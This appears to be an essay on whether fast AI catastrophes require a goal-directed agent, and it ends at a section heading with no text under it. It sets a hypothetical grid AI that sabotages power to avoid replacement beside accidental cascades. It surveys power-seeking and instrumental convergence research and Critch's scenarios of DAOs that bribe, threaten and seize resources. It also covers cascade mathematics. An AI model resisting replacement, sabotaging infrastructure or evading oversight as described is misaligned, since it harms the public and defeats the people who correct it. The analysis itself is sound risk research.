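# Whether a fast AI catastrophe requires a goal-directed agent

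## What the question asks

Accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describe how AI systems could do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a world war. In the best-known accounts, a single system has a goal, works out that people stand in its way, and takes power from them. Such a system is a goal-directed agent, meaning that it models the world, chooses actions for their expected results, and changes course when something blocks it. Other writers, some of whom study industrial accidents and have no interest in AI, describe disasters that nobody planned. The question is whether an unplanned disaster involving AI could be as large and as sudden as a planned one.

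Two invented cases show the difference. In one, an AI system that balances the power grids of a dozen countries works out that its operators plan to replace it. Over the spring it hides code of its own in the control software. One night in June it cuts the power to 900 million people. Whenever engineers restart a station by hand, the system finds another way to shut it down, and the power stays off for six weeks. Water pumps stop, hospitals run out of fuel, and several million people die.

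In the other, the same dozen countries buy grid software from different firms, and each program only protects one utility's equipment. One night, a faulty update makes a few of the programs disconnect their lines. The load shifts to neighbouring lines, whose programs disconnect in turn. Trading software, built to avoid losses, stops selling power. Large transformers overheat, and every utility was relying on the same small stock of spares. Again, 900 million people lose power for six weeks and several million die.

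### Speed, size and permanence

"Fast" here means within minutes to months, which is too quick for people to respond in the usual ways, such as holding an inquiry and changing a rule. The time is measured from when the harm begins to grow, so it excludes the spring of hidden preparation before the planned blackout and the years of software purchases before the unplanned one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar risk, in which one disruption after another weakens societies' ability to respond until a cascading breakdown ends in collapse, and only that breakdown would be fast by this definition.

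*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, spread over a wide area. Both blackouts exceed it. The threshold is loose because it counts everyone affected, whether they lose electricity or die.

Irrecoverable harm is harm after which humanity cannot return to its former position, and most large harms do not meet this definition. The Black Death killed a third of Europe and the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, yet Grey and Segerie class both as disasters that allow recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what must remain for a disaster to be recoverable: living people, enough capacity to maintain or rebuild civilisation, and some power to choose their own future. By that test, neither blackout is irrecoverable as described, because the electricity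 returns. The planned one could become so if the system used its six weeks to make sure that nobody could ever switch it off. Showing that AI could cause irrecoverable harm therefore takes more evidence than showing that it could cause a catastrophe.

"Takeover" implies that somebody ends up in charge. AI systems with goals that people would reject come to make the decisions that matter most for the future. The planned blackout might be the opening move of a takeover. The unplanned one cannot be, because nothing in it is trying to rule. So whether a takeover could happen without a goal-directed agent is close to a question about words, and the answer is no. Whether a catastrophe could is a question about the world. ("Loss of control", a phrase in wide use for both, has no single definition.)

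### Three readings of "without a goal-directed agent"

On a strict reading, a catastrophe without a goal-directed agent is one in which nothing involved has a goal, as in a landslide. No AI disaster fits this description, because companies and governments are also involved, and they have goals. The strict reading makes sense only for the steps between the trigger and the harm. For example, a wrong number might pass from one program to the next, with each performing a fixed calculation on it.

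A looser reading allows goals if they are small and none of them is to cause the disaster. The unplanned blackout fits this reading because its programs are weakly agentic, meaning that each pursues a narrow task over some steps and has no large or long-term aim. A language-model agent (a language model with tools and permission to act over many steps) also fits when its task is to book freight or patch a server.

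On another reading, the AI has no goals but its user does. A tool-like system only responds to requests, but the person making them may want to kill people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. They concede that a user could get around this design by asking the AI how to reach some goal, such as building a new weapon, carrying out the advice, reporting what happened and asking again. The user and the AI would together form a goal-directed agent, even though the AI alone is not one.

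An accident that results from an AI's planning falls outside all these readings, although people may well call it unintended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats intent and competence as separate dimensions of a risk. Its entry for sudden loss of control requires a single AI competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe, but leaves intent open. For example, an AI could carry out a plan to cover farmland with data centres and cause a famine that nobody intended.

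The answer may depend on how the question is read. An argument that great harm needs a planner does not apply to an AI used by a murderous person, because that person is the planner. Cases in which narrow programs brought down a market or a grid do not settle the question on the strict reading, because those programs had goals of a sort.

### Grades of goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is a matter of degree. At the bottom of the scale is positive feedback with no target. In an avalanche, sliding snow knocks loose more snow, which does the same in turn. The slide grows as long as its loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance, is above 1. It stops when the slope flattens or the snow runs out. An avalanche doesn't tend towards any particular size, so if half the snow were removed early on, the slide would not make up the loss. Genewein, Franklin and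 colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, note that in finite natural systems friction and outside limits typically bend runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, but an avalanche may destroy a village before the curve flattens.

A thermostat has a target. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer, until the room is back at the set temperature. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* calls a system like this an optimising system. Such a system tends to move towards one of a small set of states (the target configuration set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and it continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is placed. Moving billiard balls do not, because a ball that is nudged comes to rest somewhere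 else. A tree qualifies because it grows back after pruning, even though it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

Flint's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess, *x*, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope of the function (*x*² − 2)², which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). The function reaches its minimum of zero when *x*² equals two, so these steps move the guess towards the answer. If *x* is changed while the program is running, later steps correct it, but only within limits that are narrower than the essay suggests. If *x* is changed to −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If it is changed to 100, the next guess is about −3,900, the one after that is about 237 million, and soon the numbers are too large for the computer. Beyond a certain distance from the target, the same rule overshoots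 by more than the error it was meant to remove, so each step takes the guess further away.

Flint calls the edge of the basin its outer rim. On this account, an existential catastrophe occurs when life on Earth passes beyond its own rim. This defines "irrecoverable" without requiring an attacker, since all that counts is how far the push goes. The drawback of such a broad definition is that it arguably also covers an infection that spreads through a population, which calls for different remedies than a hostile planner does.

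Flint then adds a planner to the valley, a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, gravity leaves the ball stuck behind it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. The robot makes the system robust to many more disturbances but also fragile in a new way, because one flipped sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint sees a continuous gradient between the plain ball and the ball with a robot. Bengio and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, and add that it depends on both intelligence and the ability to act. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still have no way to act on the world. A takeover would need a highly agentic system, and Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what properties that system would need.

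Researchers disagree about where on the scale agency begins, and the usual test case is the thermostat. *Agents and Devices* (2018), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats it as a borderline case, because "if it is cold, switch on the heat" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions, so simplicity does not favour the one that mentions a goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rules the thermostat out because it compares two numbers and never weighs what the situation calls for. *Discovering Agents* (2022) tests whether a system would behave differently if its actions came to have different consequences. A thermostat already on the wall would not, so it fails the test. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the different consequences, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as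 an agent.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that measurement alone cannot settle such cases, because somebody must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Deciding which goals count is the hardest of these, because almost any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Experimenters still try to evaluate it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by altering its surroundings, giving it tasks with several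 goals, and probing its internal states.

The boundary problem arises in the unplanned blackout. We can draw the boundary around a single program that protects a transformer, or around the whole grid, which could then be described as having "wanted" to go dark. That second description makes a false prediction about barriers. If engineers cut one region off from its neighbours in time, the failures stop at the cut, whereas the hostile system in the planned blackout would look for a way across. This does not refute Abel and colleagues, since looking for a way across is itself one choice of what to count as adaptation. But the choice is useful in practice, because whether a system looks for a way across determines which defences work against it.

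### The routes, and Perrow's two conditions

Three routes to disaster without a unified planner recur in the literature. A unified planner is a single agent, or a group acting as one, that intends the outcome. A runaway optimisation loop is a process that keeps raising a measured score while its other effects grow worse. Bengio and colleagues describe how a small ambiguity in people's instructions can grow into serious harm as a system gains computing power. They have agents in mind, but a process as simple as a thermostat can also optimise for a bad target. A cascade is a chain in which each system's response to a disturbance triggers further responses in others, as in the unplanned blackout. A dangerous output is an answer, design or piece of code from a tool-like system that causes harm once a person or another machine acts on it.

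Cascades have been studied the longest. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out two conditions for them in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant five years earlier. The plant had four failures at once. Perrow writes in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that the operators would have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the core melted.

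The first condition is interactive complexity: parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody designed and operators cannot understand at the time. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government page on patient safety, describes it as a state in which no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. Perrow gives the example of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, flowed along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

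Tight coupling, the other condition, means that a disturbance in one part spreads to the others before anyone can step in. Processes cannot wait, steps must come in a fixed order, there is little slack, and the only buffers are those the designers planned. A system can meet one condition without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, yet a missing lecturer or a mistaken decision can wait until next week. A nuclear plant has both properties, and so does the grid in the unplanned blackout. Perrow counted global financial markets and software failures among the newer candidates.

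"Normal" in Perrow's title means that such accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his two conditions but reject his fatalism. They argue that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts. Backups do add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct their mistakes. The likelihood of the unplanned blackout therefore depends a good deal on how people choose to connect their machines.

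Perrow also gives a reason to doubt that accidents of this kind often grow very large. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because the other conditions were missing, such as wind blowing towards a crowd of people living close by in flimsy houses with no warning. A planner could wait for the wind to blow towards the town, but the timing of an accident is left to chance. Even Bhopal, which Perrow attributes to avoidable mistakes rather than unforeseeable interactions, killed thousands of people, while each of the invented blackouts kills millions.

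## The argument that only a planner could do irreversible harm

After an accident people start on repairs, and the wreckage does nothing to stop them. A planner can watch the repairs and undo them, as the hostile system did in the planned blackout. This difference is the basis of an argument that only a planner could do harm that lasts for good:

1. Societies recover from most shocks, including very large ones.
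2. Harm therefore becomes irrecoverable only if something keeps defeating people's attempts to correct it.
3. Only an agent that models its opponents can keep defeating them.
4. So irrecoverable harm requires such an agent.

The argument concludes only that irreversible harm requires a planner, so someone could accept every step and still expect an unplanned blackout that people recover from. The planner could also be a human user rather than an AI. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes explicit that a takeover requires a planner by definition, but the definition of irreversible harm doesn't include one, so anyone making the argument has to show that such harm requires a planner.

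### Damage that works against the clean-up

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a rogue AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI that sought power would resist the clean-up, and might be more intelligent than the people doing it. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people take that power away. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain such harm before it destroyed humanity's long-term potential. This is a judgement about likelihood, so it is weaker than the numbered argument, whose conclusion is that the harm cannot happen.

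The systems that worry Carlsmith have three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that the model is accurate enough for the system to predict what would happen if it gained power over people, or if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

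In 2021 Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both estimates cover only disasters that involve planners, so they don't measure how likely other kinds are.

### Whether agents seek power by default

A system with all three properties could keep defeating its opponents. The usual reason to think it would is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find power and survival useful. For example, an AI that books freight and an AI that looks for cancer drugs would both be unable to finish their jobs if someone switched them off.

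Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are all called instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals achieve them. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, which doesn't follow from the weaker ones. Money is useful for almost anything, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

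Thorstad accepts that training can produce misplaced goals. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. But that was a very simple system. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is weaker evidence than the key-collecting because GPT-4o only answered a question, whereas the simple agent acted.

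Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what a rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its goals. He represents this ignorance by a random utility function, which scores each possible outcome without favouring any in advance. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one choice leads straight to A while another lets the agent pick B or C later. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent keeps its options open with probability 2/3. If the choice is instead between one outcome and a later pick from 99 others, the probability rises to 99/100. But if one choice offers A or B and another offers C or D, each has probability 1/2, so the idea of power doesn't help us predict which the agent will choose.

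Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever one's goals, but argues that often nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

In a later essay, Carlsmith admits that his earlier work left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An AI with some incentive to seek power would try to seize it only if it cared about consequences far enough ahead to make use of that power. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, has no time to benefit from stolen computers. The AI must also prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best honest option, given the chance of failure and any reluctance about the steps involved. These conditions matter much less if the AI could take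 over easily and by many routes, because it would then risk little and could pick a route it didn't mind.

Doubts about instrumental convergence do not make an unplanned disaster more likely. Instrumental convergence is a reason to think that planners would defeat attempts to correct them, and step 3 is the claim that only planners could. If Thorstad is right about planners and step 3 is also true, there is less danger of irrecoverable harm from AI of any sort.

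### Recovery that fails with nobody preventing it

History partly supports the claim that societies recover. Europe, for example, survived the Black Death. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes hold back a dangerous technology: nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and societies have largely avoided human cloning. He thinks it plausible that harmful AI failures would likewise lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans. But the historical record is biased toward recovery, because no one would be left to record a catastrophe that wiped out humanity.

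Even if people usually recover from catastrophes, they can fail to recover without anything resisting them. An asteroid could kill everyone, for example. People may also fail to act. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the world's governments were discussing it at the highest level by the late 1960s, yet Carlsmith described the problem in 2021 as unsolved and getting worse. He uses this history to warn that people may not respond to early signs of power-seeking in AI. Although some of the people who emit carbon dioxide have a strategy, the gas itself has none, so the example also counts against step 2.

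A shock may also hit a society that has already lost the means to respond. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken societies until a triggering event causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. The paper's example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs run separate financial systems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

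The decline in this story takes years but the collapse could take weeks, so accumulated weakness can end in a fast catastrophe. It is less clear whether the result would be irrecoverable. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's societies depend on one another far more, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how quickly a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it. The story also includes a planner, because somebody orchestrates the cyberattack. But a faulty update might have the same effect, since on the accumulative hypothesis a modest push is enough to topple a fragile society.

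*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how societies could gradually lose their ability to respond to harm. Repeated accidents and attacks use up money and attention, as COVID-19 used up the spare capacity of British hospitals. Rich people with private doctors and gated communities notice less of the harm and have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. Bales assumes that no AI has insatiable ambitions and that change stays slow enough for people to follow, so most of this decline would not be fast. But it would leave societies more exposed to a pandemic or a nuclear war, either of which could cause a fast catastrophe.

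A takeover would also be easier if AI systems already made most of the important decisions. They would have little left to seize, and Bales points out that succeeding would take less ability and less desire for power than it would today. Slow decline and a takeover by a planner may therefore be two parts of one disaster, and evidence for either makes that disaster more likely.

### Processes that outlast the agents in them

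Bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic after another without modelling the people who use the drugs, which is a counterexample to the claim that only an agent that models its opponents can keep defeating them. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses resemble a rogue AI more closely than nuclear contamination does, but adds that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. This difference affects speed, because bacteria overcome a drug by dying in huge numbers until a few survive, whereas a planner can work out beforehand which attempts would fail.

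Competition among companies may prevent correction in a similar way. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry them out. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is at the front chooses the way, and it hardly matters who that is. It might be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by diverting that person alone.

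In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines do not. Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. They differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and in whether companies abandon the banks for digital currencies or some banks automate themselves and keep up.

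Critch explains the sameness by a control loop, in which competition brings an economy back to faster production whenever part of it slows down. If one company keeps people in charge and accepts the delay while they check each decision, its customers go to quicker rivals, it shrinks, and the economy is soon about as fast as before. A country with strict rules likewise loses business to countries with loose ones, until it relaxes its rules or loses influence. So making one AI safe, or closing one company, might not stop the process. Critch recommends easing the competitive pressure on all the companies and making sure that each agent has a strong preference against human extinction.

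A market finds ways around barriers, unlike the failures in the unplanned blackout, which stop where engineers cut the lines. No company has to plan to defeat regulation as a whole. Thousands of companies each try something, and the ones that regulators fail to stop grow. But the companies can do this only because they keep track of regulators, rivals and customers. Thermostats respond only to temperature, so even a large number of them would not find ways around a regulation. Critch's example therefore shows how correction could fail without a unified planner, but it leaves open whether correction could fail without agents.

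### Whether aligned companies would behave this way

In the comments below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the story could happen if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. Competition may force companies to produce and invest as much as they can, but it doesn't determine how they use the proceeds. A company run by an aligned AI could grow as fast as the others and still use its wealth for its shareholders, who would want to stay alive. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure it as it had to build factories. It would also explain the danger to the board and seek an agreement with other companies. Christiano thought keeping humans alive would cost a rich machine economy so little that companies could do it and remain competitive. If they didn't, the most likely explanation would be that their AIs were misaligned in the ordinary way.

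Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a number very close to 1 should not be mistaken for 1, since 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. He then described how a company's decisions might come to differ from what its owners want. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match their wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well, but they insist. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but they never manage to agree to do so. Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that early on, companies that ignored human values would gain enough of an advantage to outcompete the rest.

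The arithmetic is weaker than it looks because it assumes that small errors multiply and that nobody corrects them, which is the point in dispute. Critch suggested that a nearly aligned system might tend towards full alignment, but he doubted that this would happen from a wide range of starting points. The story about the board is more persuasive because it requires only impatience and a rival. Critch and Christiano disagree about how much a company would gain by skipping the checks, and whether companies could agree not to skip them. Carlsmith is closer to Christiano here, and says he would feel substantially better about the future if AI systems reliably behaved as their designers intended.

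### The flash economy

The production web takes years to form, but Critch also describes a fast version, the "flash economy". On day 1 a company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and, to encourage people to use it, gives away software that negotiates deals. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which do business by running code. There are dozens of DAOs by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict how human institutions will react, and one starts anonymous news sites to leak information that suits it. By day 150 the DAOs have made deals with almost every major company.

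One DAO then starts building free houses, and by the end of the year its robots are building 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might object to falling prices receive cars and yachts. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades the nuclear powers to disarm, and armed drones visit some of their leaders. Three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more a day, so one could become 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. Within months people realise what is happening, but it is too late to stop it, and eventually the land, water and air they need are gone. Critch takes no position on how fast these events could really happen.

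These organisations model their opponents, plan months ahead, bribe and threaten, and they appear to meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions. Critch expects any such story to have "multiple sources of agency". This story has no single planner, though even that is doubtful by the end, when the three factory-building DAOs agree to divide the planet between them to avoid a conflict.

Carlsmith's argument does not require a single planner. He notes that no one human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless. The flash economy is therefore an example of what he fears, and it counts only against the narrower idea that the agents must share one intention. Critch's "flash war", in which a faulty warning system sets off automatic retaliation that kills everyone, is a better candidate for irrecoverable harm without an AI planner.

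### Tools that become agents

Even if tool-like systems could cause such disasters, people may not rely on them for long. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market *want*". An investor would rather have the money than excellent advice about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds, and a traveller would rather be at the destination than know the best route there. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure for it to continue. Carlsmith adds that as AI gets faster, having a person approve each step holds up the work more, which gives companies a reason to remove that person.

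Carlsmith describes other ways developers could end up with agents rather than tools. Training one general planner and adapting it to many jobs may take fewer resources than building a tool for each job. Planning might also develop in a system whose designers never intended it, because it helps with the task they set. Several tools can also act together as an agent. One program could propose business plans, another predict what each plan would earn, another predict whether a panel of judges would find it legal and ethical, and another split the chosen plan into tasks for further programs. Together, these programs would do the work of a chief executive trying to enrich the company, even though no single program has that goal.

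Such predictions call for caution. People have often assumed that an AI would need some ability to perform a task because humans use that ability, and Carlsmith thinks their record is poor. In 2021 he considered it possible that strategically aware planners would never become an important part of the economy. In a later essay, however, he judges that existing AI agents already meet many of the planning and motivational conditions for seeking power, though whether seeking power would benefit them is a separate question.

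If Branwen is right, the period in which the main danger comes from tools alone may be short, but it could still be long enough for a fast catastrophe. Carlsmith also expects planners to work alongside a wide variety of simpler systems. The programs that protect transformers and trade electricity could therefore still trigger one another after agents arrive, with agents giving them instructions faster than any human operator could.

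## Mathematical models of loops and cascades

Programs that trigger one another can turn a small disturbance into a large one without any of them planning to. Fairly simple mathematics describes when this happens, and researchers have measured some of the quantities it uses in real markets and power grids.

### Loop gain

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at about $35. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, kept checking the page until he saw the pattern in the prices. He described it in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database has archived.

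Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had excellent customer ratings, and if someone ordered a copy, it could buy one elsewhere and keep the difference.

The loop gain is the product of the two multipliers, 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in about 52 days. Eisen's figures fit this rate, since eight cycles raise an early price of $3,536,675.57 to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

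Neither program would have done this alone. If profnath's price had stayed fixed, bordeebook would have added 27% once and stopped. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the loop gain would have been about 0.997 and prices would have drifted down. Anyone inspecting only one of the programs would have found a fairly ordinary pricing rule.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed how high it was. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, about 1.27 times profnath's, so bordeebook's rule was still running. Resetting a price does not change the loop gain, so if profnath had returned to its old multiplier, the price would have passed $23 million again 51 days later.

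### Branching

When a disturbance spreads through many parts, counting failures is easier than following one number round a loop. The branching ratio, *R*, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. On average, one failure triggers *R* more, those trigger *R*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*). That is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *R* is close to 1, a change too small to notice can make the average cascade ten times as large.

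When each failure triggers more than one other on average, a cascade can grow until nothing susceptible is left, but it may also die out early by chance. If the average is two and the number follows a Poisson distribution, about one cascade in five dies out early.

In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) estimated the ratio for the transmission lines of a large North American utility. They grouped 10,942 automatic outages from 14 years of records by time, with a gap of an hour or more starting a new cascade. About 84% of the cascades never spread beyond the initial outages. On average each outage led to 0.28 others, which implies a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one.

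The average combines very different ratios, 0.13 for cascades without weather-related outages and 0.55 for cascades with them. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because a storm can bring down two lines independently, and grouping outages by time counts both as one cascade. Even so, a grid that is far from the threshold on most days may be much closer to it during a storm.

Estimates for financial markets are higher and more disputed. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, modelled price changes in a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with each change briefly making further changes more likely. They found a ratio of about 0.3 in 1998 and between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, with a peak of 0.95 during the crash of May 2010. They linked the rise to the growth of automated trading.

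In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud found instead that the ratio had been close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. Filimonov and Sornette had looked at windows of 10 to 30 minutes, which miss slower reactions. As trading became faster, more reactions fell inside the window, so the measured ratio rose. To test this explanation, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data with a ratio of exactly 1 and shortened only the reaction time. Filimonov and Sornette's method produced much the same false rise on these data.

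On this evidence, automation made the market react faster but did not make each event trigger more events. A ratio near 1 is also less alarming in a market than in a power grid, because the events here include every small price movement, up or down.

### Response time

Speed matters because people need time to respond. Harm that doubles every minute grows to 32 times its original size in 5 minutes and about 1.07 billion times in 30. Stopping it after 5 minutes instead of 30 therefore reduces the harm by a factor of more than 33 million.

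This holds only while there is something left to harm. Suppose a fault starts on one machine, the number of infected machines doubles every minute, and only 10,000 machines can be infected. All of them are infected after about 14 minutes. Halting the fault at minute 5 saves 9,968 machines, and halting it at minute 20 saves none.

Whether a response comes in time depends on how many doublings happen first. The price of Eisen's book doubled about every three days, so a seller who checked once a day would have caught the error when the price was 27% too high. Dobson and colleagues note that automatic protection on a power grid usually finishes acting within a minute and operators within an hour. If harm doubled every minute, it would double sixty times in that hour, and the operators would be far too late.

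This is the argument for circuit breakers, automatic rules that halt a process when it moves too far or too fast. But automatic protection can also spread a cascade, as it did in the unplanned blackout, so a circuit breaker helps only if halting one part does not overload another.

### Interdependent networks

A fixed branching ratio also assumes that the system stays equally fragile as it fails. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). Their example is a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer to control it, and each computer needs one particular station for electricity. A station or computer (a node) works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

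Suppose some stations fail at random. Their computers fail with them, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers stop working, so their stations fail too, and this may cut off more stations. The failures pass back and forth until they stop or destroy both networks.

For randomly connected networks, the threshold depends on *k*, the average number of links per node. A single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial failure, while a pair of interdependent networks needs about 2.4554/*k* to survive. With three links per node, a single network can lose up to two-thirds of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 18%. If the initial loss is just below that threshold, the cascade stops with about 42% of the nodes still working, but if it is just above, almost all of them fail.

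The model also shows that a few heavily connected hubs, which network designers commonly rely on to limit the damage from random failures, protect a pair of networks less well than a single one. A hub in a pair may depend on a node with only one or two links, and it fails when that node does.

Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, explain the sudden collapse in terms of branching. At the threshold, each failure triggers one more on average, so the number of failures per round hardly changes for many rounds. Some cascades die out during this plateau. In the others, the main cluster gets thinner, so each new failure cuts off more nodes than the last. The average then rises above 1 and the network collapses. In an epidemic, this average falls instead, because each infection leaves fewer people to infect. An operator watching the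 network would see a steady number of failures until shortly before the collapse.

*Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, reports that physicists have produced the abrupt collapse in the laboratory with coupled layers of superconductors. Power grids and computer networks may not behave like superconductors, however. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues object that failures spread differently in real infrastructure, and that the simple models ignore the benefits of connection. For example, connected computers can control a grid intelligently during a cascade, so more connection can reduce the risk.

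The initial damage also has to be large unless the networks are sparse. With five links per node, random failures must remove about half the nodes before the pair of networks collapses. Time in the model is measured in rounds of failure rather than minutes, so the model by itself cannot show that a collapse would be fast.

### A model of AI-managed wealth

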